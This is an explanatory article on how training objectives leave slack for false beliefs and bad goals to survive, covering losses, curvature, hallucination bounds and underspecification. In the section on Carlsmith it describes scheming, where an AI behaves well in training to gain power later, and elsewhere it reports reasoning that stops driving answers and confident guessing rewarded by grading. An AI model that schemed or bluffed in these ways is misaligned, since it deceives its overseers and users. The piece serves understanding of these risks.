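# Slack in Training Objectives: How False Beliefs and Bad Values in AI Models Go Unpunished

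## What training punishes and what it leaves alone

Slack in a training objective is the freedom it leaves an AI model to be wrong or have bad values with little or no penalty. Developers shape a modern model's behaviour by choosing a score, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model to improve that score. The procedure works against any error that makes the score worse, but not against errors that leave it unchanged, so a model can keep those errors throughout training and carry them into use.

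### How training changes a model

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations governed by numbers called weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that deep learning adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes on its training examples, and that nobody writes the resulting rules by hand.

The measure of the mistakes is the loss. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their usual loss is the average surprise at the next token: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred pays 4.6. For whole texts x drawn from a training distribution p, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models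 Hallucinate*, write the loss of a model p̂ as

L(p̂) = E over x from p of [−log p̂(x)].

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. If changing a parameter slightly makes no difference to the loss on the current examples, its entry in the gradient is zero, and those examples don't push it in either direction.

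Most language-model training adds a second update. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, write the two separately, for parameters θ:

θ′ = θ − γ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

θ(next) = θ′ − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate, m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second line is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter towards zero by a fixed fraction, whatever the data contain. Developers commonly set its strength, λ, to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a parameter that had no effect on the loss would then lose 0.003 percent of its size per step, and about 95 percent over 100,000 steps. Few real parameters are like this, because each takes part in many behaviours and usually affects the loss through some of them. Still, decay acts even where changing the parameters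 would not affect the loss, and it changes properties of the model that the loss does not measure. Han and colleagues found that models trained with more decay than the default learned new tasks better afterwards, in some cases despite a worse loss at the end of their first training.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole training process for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and everything after them took about nine.

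Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers, usually with the same loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. The scorer may be a second model that has learned to imitate human preferences, or a program that compares the final answer with a known solution. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning updates the model token by token, while learning from human feedback tunes the response as a whole. A single reward may therefore cover several pages of text.

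### Belief and disposition

Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently predicts and answers as though the claim were true. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has inner experience. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show one way to test for this kind of belief. They trained a Llama model on invented documents until it accepted various falsehoods, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then gave it tasks where the false temperature would matter but the request didn't mention it: writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also argued with the model, told it to distrust what it had just learned, and compared its internal activity on false and true claims.

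A model can act on a false belief in some kinds of situations but not others, and training covers only some of these situations. One model that had learned a false law of gravity, with an inverse cube in place of the inverse square, used that law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. Values and goals are dispositions that organise many others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, similarly treats motivations as a way of modelling what an AI does with its inputs, without claiming that any part of the network is structured like a motive. Its definition is broad enough to count "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" as a motivation.

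### How an error escapes correction

Some errors survive because the situation that would expose them never arises in training. A model whose training text stops in 2023 will treat Bashar al-Assad as the ruler of Syria. His government fell in December 2024, so nothing in the text could have raised the loss on that belief. Slocum and colleagues included events of this kind in their tests, and even the original Llama model, before they modified it, leaned towards versions of recent history in which the surprising event had not happened. More passes over the same text would not correct such errors, because the text does not cover the events.

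In other cases the error does appear in training, but in a part of the output that isn't scored. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often checks only the final answer, so a model can write reasoning that has little to do with how it reached that answer and still receive the full reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They cut a model's reasoning short at each successive token, made it answer immediately, and compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two hardly differ, the reasoning had little effect on the answer. On 19 of 40 tasks the reasoning of a small Qwen model mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it ended up with almost no influence.

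*The Policy Cliff* (2025) expresses the general case as R(true) = R(train) + R(missing), where R(true) is the reward the designers want and R(train) is the reward used in training. A model can be optimal for R(train) while scoring lower than it could on R(true). The missing component is often modest, such as an instruction about format or style.

Rewarding only the right answer can still indirectly shape an unscored part of the output, such as the reasoning, when the answer depends on it. Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning reliably became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They explain the results on the other tasks by saying that the model could solve them without reasoning, and training it to answer directly did about as well there.

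Developers can also score the part that training neglects. Yu and colleagues added a reward for reasoning that influences the answer, and accuracy did not fall. The Chinese company DeepSeek has done something similar twice. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the output of an early reasoning model mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company made consistent language a target of later training. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to find faults in the proof itself.

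Training may also penalize an error, but too weakly to remove it reliably. An unscored part of the output is the limiting case of this weak pressure, because errors there receive no penalty. Suppose that somebody's birthday appears once in 5.9 trillion training tokens, in an obituary, and that the model spreads its guess evenly over the 365 days of the year. Not knowing the date adds about 5.9 nats to the loss at that point, which raises the average loss over the whole run by about a trillionth of a nat. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many texts repeat it.

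"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also derives a lower bound on factual errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The bound comes more from gaps in the training data than from weak training pressure, because the share of facts seen once can be used to estimate how much remains unseen, by an argument of Alan Turing's.

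Training can put only weak pressure on wrong goals, just as it can on false beliefs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers an agent that has learned a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations. If the two goals rarely call for different behaviour, an agent with the wrong goal is nearly optimal on average. For example, if every situation carries the same reward and the agent earns nothing in the one in a thousand where the goals differ, it still collects 99.9 percent of what a perfect agent would.

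### Errors that training rewards

Training can also reward an error. Many people write that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and a model that expects this claim predicts such text better, and so has a lower loss, than one that expects a correction. Kalai and colleagues list copying from faulty text among the causes of false statements, but they also blame the way models are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under those rules, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so if developers tune their models to do well on such tests, they reward guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

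Errors that training rewards come from a wrong objective, not from slack. More training on the same data gives weak penalties more time to correct errors, but it doesn't correct errors in situations that training never covers. It makes rewarded errors worse, or at least more firmly fixed. Whether a falsehood is rewarded can also change between stages, since post-training often punishes misconceptions that pretraining rewarded. A claim that an error "went unpunished" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which score was used in training.

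### Carlsmith's account of slack

The word "slack", as applied to training, comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he asks whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Much of his argument depends on whether training is sensitive to small differences in reward between one kind of model and another.

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, compares training to two firms. The first is a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in generating profits, so the employees who remain will be intent on profit, or on what their supervisors take to be profit. At the second, employees drink martinis at lunch, follow projects only loosely connected with the business, and need to bring in some money only some of the time. Training with little slack resembles the first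 firm. If a certain kind of model would earn less reward than its abilities allow, that is a strong reason to think such training will not produce it, but only a weak reason when training has a lot of slack. For example, a model trained to help with science might develop a general drive of curiosity that sometimes makes it less helpful. Strict training would probably remove that drive, while lax training might leave it in place.

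Carlsmith distinguishes slack from the variety of situations in training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and every gold object in its training environments is a coin. A model that seeks gold objects of any kind collects exactly as many coins as a model that seeks coins, so even intense pressure for reward cannot favour one over the other. Slack would also allow models that collect fewer coins because they sometimes chase red things or spend too long thinking. Carlsmith suggests that longer training on more data might reduce slack, but to expose a preference for gold in general, developers must build an environment in which, say, a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin, and reward only the coin.

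Weak pressure here means slack in Carlsmith's sense, and the gold coins are an example of missing coverage. The broader sense of slack includes both, because both allow a false belief or a bad goal to survive training. Machine-learning researchers use a related term, underspecification, for training that can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

Carlsmith guesses, naively by his own account, that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning does. One reason to think so is that pretraining scores every token, whereas a reward may score only the end of a long answer. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded,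 so their behaviour stays closer to what pretraining produced. But the birthday in the obituary was an example of slack in pretraining. A loss that scores every token can still put almost no weight on a particular error, and which stage leaves more slack probably depends on the error.

Carlsmith has no good way to make the concept of slack precise and thinks it might prove misleading. In a rough calculation that uses it, he estimates that scheming requires extra reasoning equal to about 0.1 percent of a model's computation, and that a simpler goal saves about 0.0001 percent of its parameters. He does not know whether training responds to differences of that size. Other choices, such as when to stop the run, could easily have a much larger effect.

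Carlsmith leans towards wanting less slack, because strict training makes it easier to predict what sort of model will result. Some people instead hope that when the reward is faulty, slack will let the model turn out better than its reward. Carlsmith suspects this is wishful thinking, since freedom to depart from the reward is not in itself a reason to expect improvement. But slack doesn't by itself make a model worse either. An error that the loss ignores might stay unchanged for the rest of training, shrink through weight decay, or get worse as a side effect of training on something else. Biologists see a similar range of outcomes in traits that natural selection no longer maintains. So even after identifying what a training objective fails to constrain, we still need to ask whether errors accumulate there.

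## How strongly the loss resists a particular error

A rough estimate of the pressure against an error is the amount it adds to the average loss, which is how often it affects a prediction multiplied by how much it raises the loss when it does. The birthday in the obituary was an extreme case because that error could raise the loss only once in the whole training run. Most false beliefs affect predictions more often, and for them this estimate alone is a poor guide to whether training will remove the error.

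### Frequency times cost

Suppose that a false belief affects a model's prediction at one token in 10 million and costs 3 nats there. (Nats are the units of a loss computed with natural logarithms.) An extra 3 nats means that the model gives the right token about a twentieth of the probability it should, say 4 percent instead of 80. The average loss rises by

3 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.0000003 nats.

Training may still respond to this difference, although it is too small to see on a training curve and Carlsmith wondered whether training can respond to similarly tiny ones. Training takes gradient steps on batches of examples rather than comparing average losses, and a run of 10 trillion tokens includes this context a million times.

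Each of those occurrences pushes against the error. A language model computes a score for every candidate next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient raises the right token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that token. At a probability of 4 percent, the push is 96 percent of its maximum, however rare the context is.

With batches of 4 million tokens, the context appears in about a third of the batches, and averaging over the batch divides its push by 4 million. Both effects slow learning less than one might expect, because the update rule in the previous section divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's typical size. If all of a parameter's gradients shrink by the same factor, its updates stay almost the same. A parameter used only in this context would still move about half as fast as one that every batch pushed equally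 hard in the same direction.

Few parameters serve only one context, so the push is combined with pushes from everything else in the batch. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) describes gradient noise as the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the gradient on all the data. Pushes in a consistent direction add up in proportion to their number, while random pushes add up only in proportion to its square root. Suppose each occurrence of the rare context moves a shared parameter 1 unit the right way, and the rest of each batch moves it about 100 units in a random direction. Over the run's 2.5 million batches, the consistent pushes total 1,000,000 units and the random ones about 158,000, so the correction outweighs the noise. If the context were a thousand times rarer, the consistent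 pushes would total only 1,000 units, far less than the noise.

More data doesn't help when correcting the error makes the model worse at predicting something common. Suppose the least disruptive correction raises the loss on the word "the", which is one token in 20, by 0.00001 nats. That adds 0.0000005 nats to the average loss, more than the correction removes elsewhere. Training will then preserve the error, and a longer run won't change this because it brings more of both contexts in the same proportion. A larger model might have enough capacity to correct the error without affecting its predictions of "the". This competition for capacity is the hardest part of the estimate because it depends on how the network stores its other knowledge.

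The same calculation applies to a bad disposition in reinforcement learning, but the number of examples is usually much smaller. If the disposition affects one answer in 10 million and the run contains a million answers, there is about a 10 percent chance that it appears at least once. The probability that a situation with frequency f is absent from N independent examples is about e^(−Nf). An error that pretraining would punish a million times may therefore be a case of missing coverage in a shorter run, even if the penalty for each occurrence is severe.

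### Curvature and flat directions

Multiplying an error's frequency by the loss it adds each time works only for errors that somebody has already thought of. The geometry of the loss shows more generally how far a trained model could change before the loss noticeably rose.

At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the effect of a small change d in the parameters depends on the second derivatives:

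ΔL ≈ ½ dᵀHd

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entries show how fast each parameter's gradient changes as each parameter moves. For movement along an eigenvector of H, the formula reduces to ½λs², where s is the distance moved and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction.

If the loss may rise by 0.001, the parameters can move a distance of √(2 × 0.001/λ) in a direction with curvature λ. This distance is about 0.0045 when the curvature is 100 and about 4.5 when it is 0.0001, so the parameters can move a thousand times further in the flat direction.

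Large networks seem to have many flat directions. Yang and colleagues report from earlier studies that, after training, most eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to zero and only a few are much larger. Fjellström and Nyström (2022) describe the same pattern in *Deep Learning, Stochastic Gradient Descent and Diffusion Maps*. Both papers discuss overparameterized networks, by which Yang and colleagues mean networks with far more parameters than training examples. A language model is usually pretrained on more tokens than it has parameters, so its Hessian may not have exactly the same pattern of eigenvalues.

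But rare contexts create flat directions even in an enormous dataset. The Hessian is an average over the training data, so each context contributes its curvature multiplied by its frequency. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one token in a million and none for the rest, its overall curvature is 0.0001. If the average loss is allowed to rise by 0.001 nats, the loss at each affected token can rise by 1,000 nats, far more than it takes to ruin every prediction there. People who ask about the rare subject could then get bad answers from a model whose average loss has barely changed.

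Gradient noise also depends on the curvature of the loss. Fjellström and Nyström approximate the covariance of the noise late in training as the Hessian divided by the batch size. The noise is therefore weakest where the loss is flattest, though small random movements might still add up over a long run. In a two-parameter model, Yang and colleagues show that this uneven noise steers training towards flatter solutions among those with equal loss.

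The formula holds only close to a minimum, and a movement of 4.5 may well reach a region where the curvature is different. Developers also often stop training before the model reaches a minimum, in which case the gradient still matters. Curvature also depends on the scale of the parameters. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the curvatures without changing any output.

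That last example also shows why flatness alone doesn't imply slack in what the model believes or does. Moving along a flat direction matters only if it changes a prediction on some input that the training data barely covered.

For example, a model might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ after training only on data where x₁ and x₂ are equal. The training loss then depends only on the sum of the weights. Weights of (1, 1) and (5, −3) have the same sum, so they have the same training loss, and both give 4 on the input (2, 2). But on the input (2, 0), the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 10.

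### Local ensembles

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) turns this idea into a score for individual inputs. The paper calls a prediction underdetermined if many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the type of model and the loss. The usual way to find such predictions is to train many models from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Local ensembles estimate this disagreement from a single trained model.

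The method first finds the m directions in which the loss curves most and treats everything at right angles to them as flat. For a new input x, it then computes g(x), the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to its parameters, which measures how the prediction would respond to a small change in each of them. The score is the size of the part of that gradient that lies in the flat directions:

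E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖

The columns of U are the flat eigenvectors. Small random changes to the parameters within the flat directions spread out the predictions at x in proportion to this score. In the example with two weights, the flat direction is (1, −1)/√2 and the gradient of the prediction is (x₁, x₂), so the score is |x₁ − x₂|/√2. It is zero at (2, 2), where every well-fitting model agrees, and about 1.41 at (2, 0).

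Madras and colleagues tested whether the score tracks actual disagreement between networks. On each of four small datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in random seed and compared the average score at each test input with the spread of the 20 predictions. The correlation ranged from 0.50 on diabetes data to 0.87 on wine data. They also added artificial features that were tied together in training, much like x₁ and x₂ above, and broke the tie at test time. The score identified the affected inputs better than methods based on distance from known examples.

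Their results on photographs were less consistent. They trained a network to classify celebrities as male or not, using only photographs in which that label matched whether the person wore glasses. The network misclassified 3 percent of photographs in which the two matched and 98 percent of those in which they didn't. One version of the score ranked a photograph from this blind spot above an ordinary one 77 percent of the time, slightly better than the 74 percent achieved by looking for low confidence. When the label was "attractive", the figure for the same version was 45 percent, a little worse than chance. A second version did slightly better on "attractive" but much worse than chance on "male".

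The choice of m also matters, since too small a value counts well-constrained directions as flat and too large a value leaves out some flat ones. In the photograph experiments m was 3,000, and each of those eigenvectors is as long as the model's whole list of parameters, which would be a serious obstacle to using the method on a large language model. The method also looks only at the neighbourhood of one solution, so it misses disagreement with models that training might have reached elsewhere. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) nevertheless recommends the score, because a reliable model should warn its user when the training data doesn't determine a prediction.

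Local ensembles can flag a question about an obscure person as underdetermined, but only if someone supplies the question. They don't estimate how many such questions there are.

### Facts that appear once

For one class of facts, the training data gives an estimate. The bound from the previous section ties a freshly pretrained model's errors about birthdays to the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

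The argument starts from Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, 2,000 of which concern someone who appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the person it concerns appears nowhere else is 2,000 in 10,000, or a fifth. By the same reasoning, about a fifth of further statements should concern people who aren't in the collection. The number of facts seen once therefore indicates how many other facts are missing. The facts seen once need not be the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorized them all.

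A model that reproduces the statistics of its training text will state strangers' birthdays about as often as the text does. It has no way to infer the dates, so only about one in 365 will be correct. It could avoid these errors by repeating only statements from its training text, or by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict ordinary text badly.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by using the language model as a classifier. They mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal share of falsehoods, picked uniformly from a set E of plausible ones. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of falsehoods. They then prove that

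err ≥ 2 · err(classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof has two parts, one for each kind of mistake the classifier can make. A falsehood that the classifier wrongly accepts makes up at least 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it is at least twice as common in the output. True statements that the classifier wrongly rejects make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be false, because there are few valid statements and any that fall below the threshold each have a low probability.

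Pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. They show that δ is exactly the rate at which the loss changes as that factor moves away from one. If δ weren't zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, and training can easily make it because it involves so much text at once. The loss thus puts strong pressure on the model to be calibrated but almost none to get any particular birthday right, and this combination produces confident false dates.

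For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound takes a form that one can calculate from the data. With at least 99 percent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them that concern a fact seen only once. With a million examples and sr at 20 percent, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 7.7 percent of the time. With 100 million examples the figure is 18 percent, and it approaches about 19.5 as N grows. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and errs at a rate of roughly sr, so in this setting the bound can't be much higher.

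*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the theory separates arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by seeing them, from systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model can get 17 + 38 = 55 right without having seen it. The bound also misses some errors that it might seem to cover. In the journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that language models have been notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network is a worse store of titles than a database. Repetition adds pressure against such errors, but the model's limited capacity or poor representation can still preserve them.

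Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, under the original theory's assumptions, a model can't avoid making false statements by giving up calibration if it keeps producing statements that aren't in its training data. They call this tendency innovation, and prove that with high probability it leads to false statements however large the corpus is. The result depends on the strong assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but much less reasonable for a model that can do arithmetic or work out a consequence of what it has read, because its new statements needn't be guesses.

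Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts were repeated in the training data. They began with simple models that choose each item based on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with a lower bound on the false share that subtracts miscalibration.

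Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies. In one run with a small T5 model, 28 percent of the facts appeared once. Late in training, they began showing the model a random 5 percent of the examples ten times as often. False statements fell by about 40 percent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Miao and Kearns explain that the model, which hadn't learned the missing facts, became overconfident about the repeated examples and so generated fewer statements on subjects where it had to guess. The effect also depended on timing in a way the theory doesn't predict. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models worse, and early repetition reduced their false statements by only 8 to 10 percent.

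These experiments support the general relationship more than any exact rate. Miao and Kearns found that the effect's strength varied considerably with the model type and the data, and they chose not to treat the bound as an equation. Kalai and Vempala, who devised the theory, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

### Grading that rewards guesses

False answers still aren't inevitable in a finished product. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues note that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They argue separately that post-training hasn't taught models to do so reliably because grading rewards them for answering even when uncertain.

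On most benchmarks, as described earlier, a guess costs nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score becomes

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if q is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent, for example, a mistake costs three points.

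The grading rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −4.8. When Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's.

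They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who judged models by accuracy, the usual headline figure, would therefore reject the remedy. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty for errors tested, including zero. With penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

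The experiment shows that accuracy scores can lead developers to choose the wrong method, but not how much of the guessing in current models came from such choices. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between using a benchmark to decide which model to release and training on it. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention directly affects the release decision, but it affects training only where developers train on the benchmark.

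The same paper notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess has a reasonable chance of being right. Suppose a model knows nothing about 5 percent of the questions on a test. If each has four options, guessing raises its score by an average of 1.25 percentage points. If each asks for a birthday, guessing adds about 0.014 points, and if each asks for the title of a dissertation, it adds practically nothing. Grading therefore explains bluffing on multiple-choice tests better than it explains an invented dissertation title, unless the model learned a general habit of answering because guessing raised its score on other questions.

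Training can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports reinforcement learning in which "I don't know" earned a separate reward. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. How large the reward should be is still an open question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom say how confident they want an answer to be, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still have to judge the stakes itself in ordinary use.

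### Tokens almost absent from training

The loss puts the least pressure, close to none, on how a model handles certain tokens in its own vocabulary. Developers normally fix the list of tokens before training, using a separate program that looks for common strings in a sample of text. If a string is common in that sample but missing from the main training text, the vocabulary includes a token that almost never appears in training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit user's name, which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins wrote about in 2023 after finding that GPT models failed to repeat it on request. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) is about finding such undertrained tokens automatically.

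A model typically stores two lists of numbers for each token, one to represent it as input and one to score it as a possible next token. If a token never appears in the training text, the gradient of the loss with respect to its input list is exactly zero. Apart from weight decay, nothing changes those numbers from their random initial values, and the rest of the network never learns to interpret them.

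The output list does receive some training. Whenever the model gives the token any probability, the gradient lowers its score, because the correct token is always a different one. The reduction is proportional to the token's remaining probability, so it is already weak at one in 100,000 and almost zero at one in a billion. Training therefore teaches the model not to write the token, but not what to do when it reads it. Some models use the same list for input and output. In those models the token's input numbers do change, but only in ways that make the model less likely to write it.

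Training hardly corrects a model's errors on a token that appears ten times in 10 trillion. Even if the model's confusion adds 10 nats to the loss each time, the average loss rises by only a hundred-billionth of a nat, and ten gradient contributions have little effect amid the noise of millions of batches. Developers can find these tokens by counting how often each one appears, but the contexts in which a false belief or a bad disposition would matter are much harder to count because they may have no particular word in common.

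## Models with equal scores that behave differently

Nobody can list all the contexts that training neglects, but running the same training several times can reveal some of what it leaves undetermined. If the resulting models get equal scores but behave differently in some context, the data and the loss did not determine how a model should behave there.

### Underspecification and conflicting data

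In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) define a machine-learning pipeline as the full procedure for training and testing a model, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The test normally uses held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe the problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces.

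A conflict between the training data and the conditions of use is a different problem. Suppose a model learns to estimate house prices from old sales, and prices have since doubled. Every model that fits the old sales well will be wrong today, and any model that is right today must score worse on the old data.

Underspecification is more like Carlsmith's gold-coin example, where a model with the intended goal scores exactly as well as one that seeks anything gold. The pipeline could return the model with the intended goal without any loss in score, but the score doesn't favor that model over the other.

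### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two parameters. β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when almost everybody is susceptible, and D is the average number of days an infection lasts. If S people out of N are still susceptible and I are infected, then

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

At the start, S is almost equal to N, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore give a precise estimate of this difference but almost no information about β and D separately.

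The later course of the epidemic depends on both the transmission rate β and the duration of infection D. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, which doubles them about once a week. A five-day infection with β = 0.3 fits this growth, and so does a 20-day infection with β = 0.15. Each early case infects R = βD people, which is 1.5 for the short infection and 3 for the long one. The largest share of the population infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, or about 6 percent for the short infection and 30 percent for the long one.

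The pair of values a fitting program returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as its starting guess. Fitting the early weeks more precisely hardly helps, because the two curves barely differ in those weeks. A small study of how long patients stay infectious would show which pair is correct much sooner than waiting for the peak.

### Changing only the random seed

A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to work out by hand which combinations of values are consistent with the data. D'Amour and colleagues instead trained sets of models with the same code, data and settings, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the program's random number generator. It normally determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training examples, neither of which has anything to do with the task.

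The researchers first checked that the models had nearly equal scores on held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which measure performance on a different kind of input or reliance on a particular kind of information. If stress-test scores vary much more across the models than held-out scores do, the training pipeline leaves the tested behaviour partly to chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A developer who looked only at the ordinary scores would have no reason to prefer any of the 50. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern, even though only the random seed for fine-tuning varied.

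The medical cases involved changes that a hospital might encounter. D'Amour and Heller describe models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When the photographs came from a type of camera absent from training, the models' accuracy varied more between seeds than the ordinary test suggested. Models for recognising skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied. Other models predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, and the seed affected how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus signals from the hospital's operations.

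Models trained with different seeds may score similarly on a stress test because they all make the same mistake. Changing the seed also reveals only the solutions that the training procedure tends to reach, so models with equal loss can differ more than the test shows.

### One hundred versions of BERT

An experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produced both a wide spread in behavior and a shared mistake. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

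Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. On average, any two runs gave the same answer on 93 percent of the examples. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed so that simple rules fail. One such rule is to accept any conclusion whose words all appear in the first sentence. It works for many natural examples, but it also implies that if the doctor visited the lawyer, then the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a mean of 19 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so a run that scored 0 was applying the wrong rule every time. When a phrase such as "behind the manager" created the misleading overlap, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

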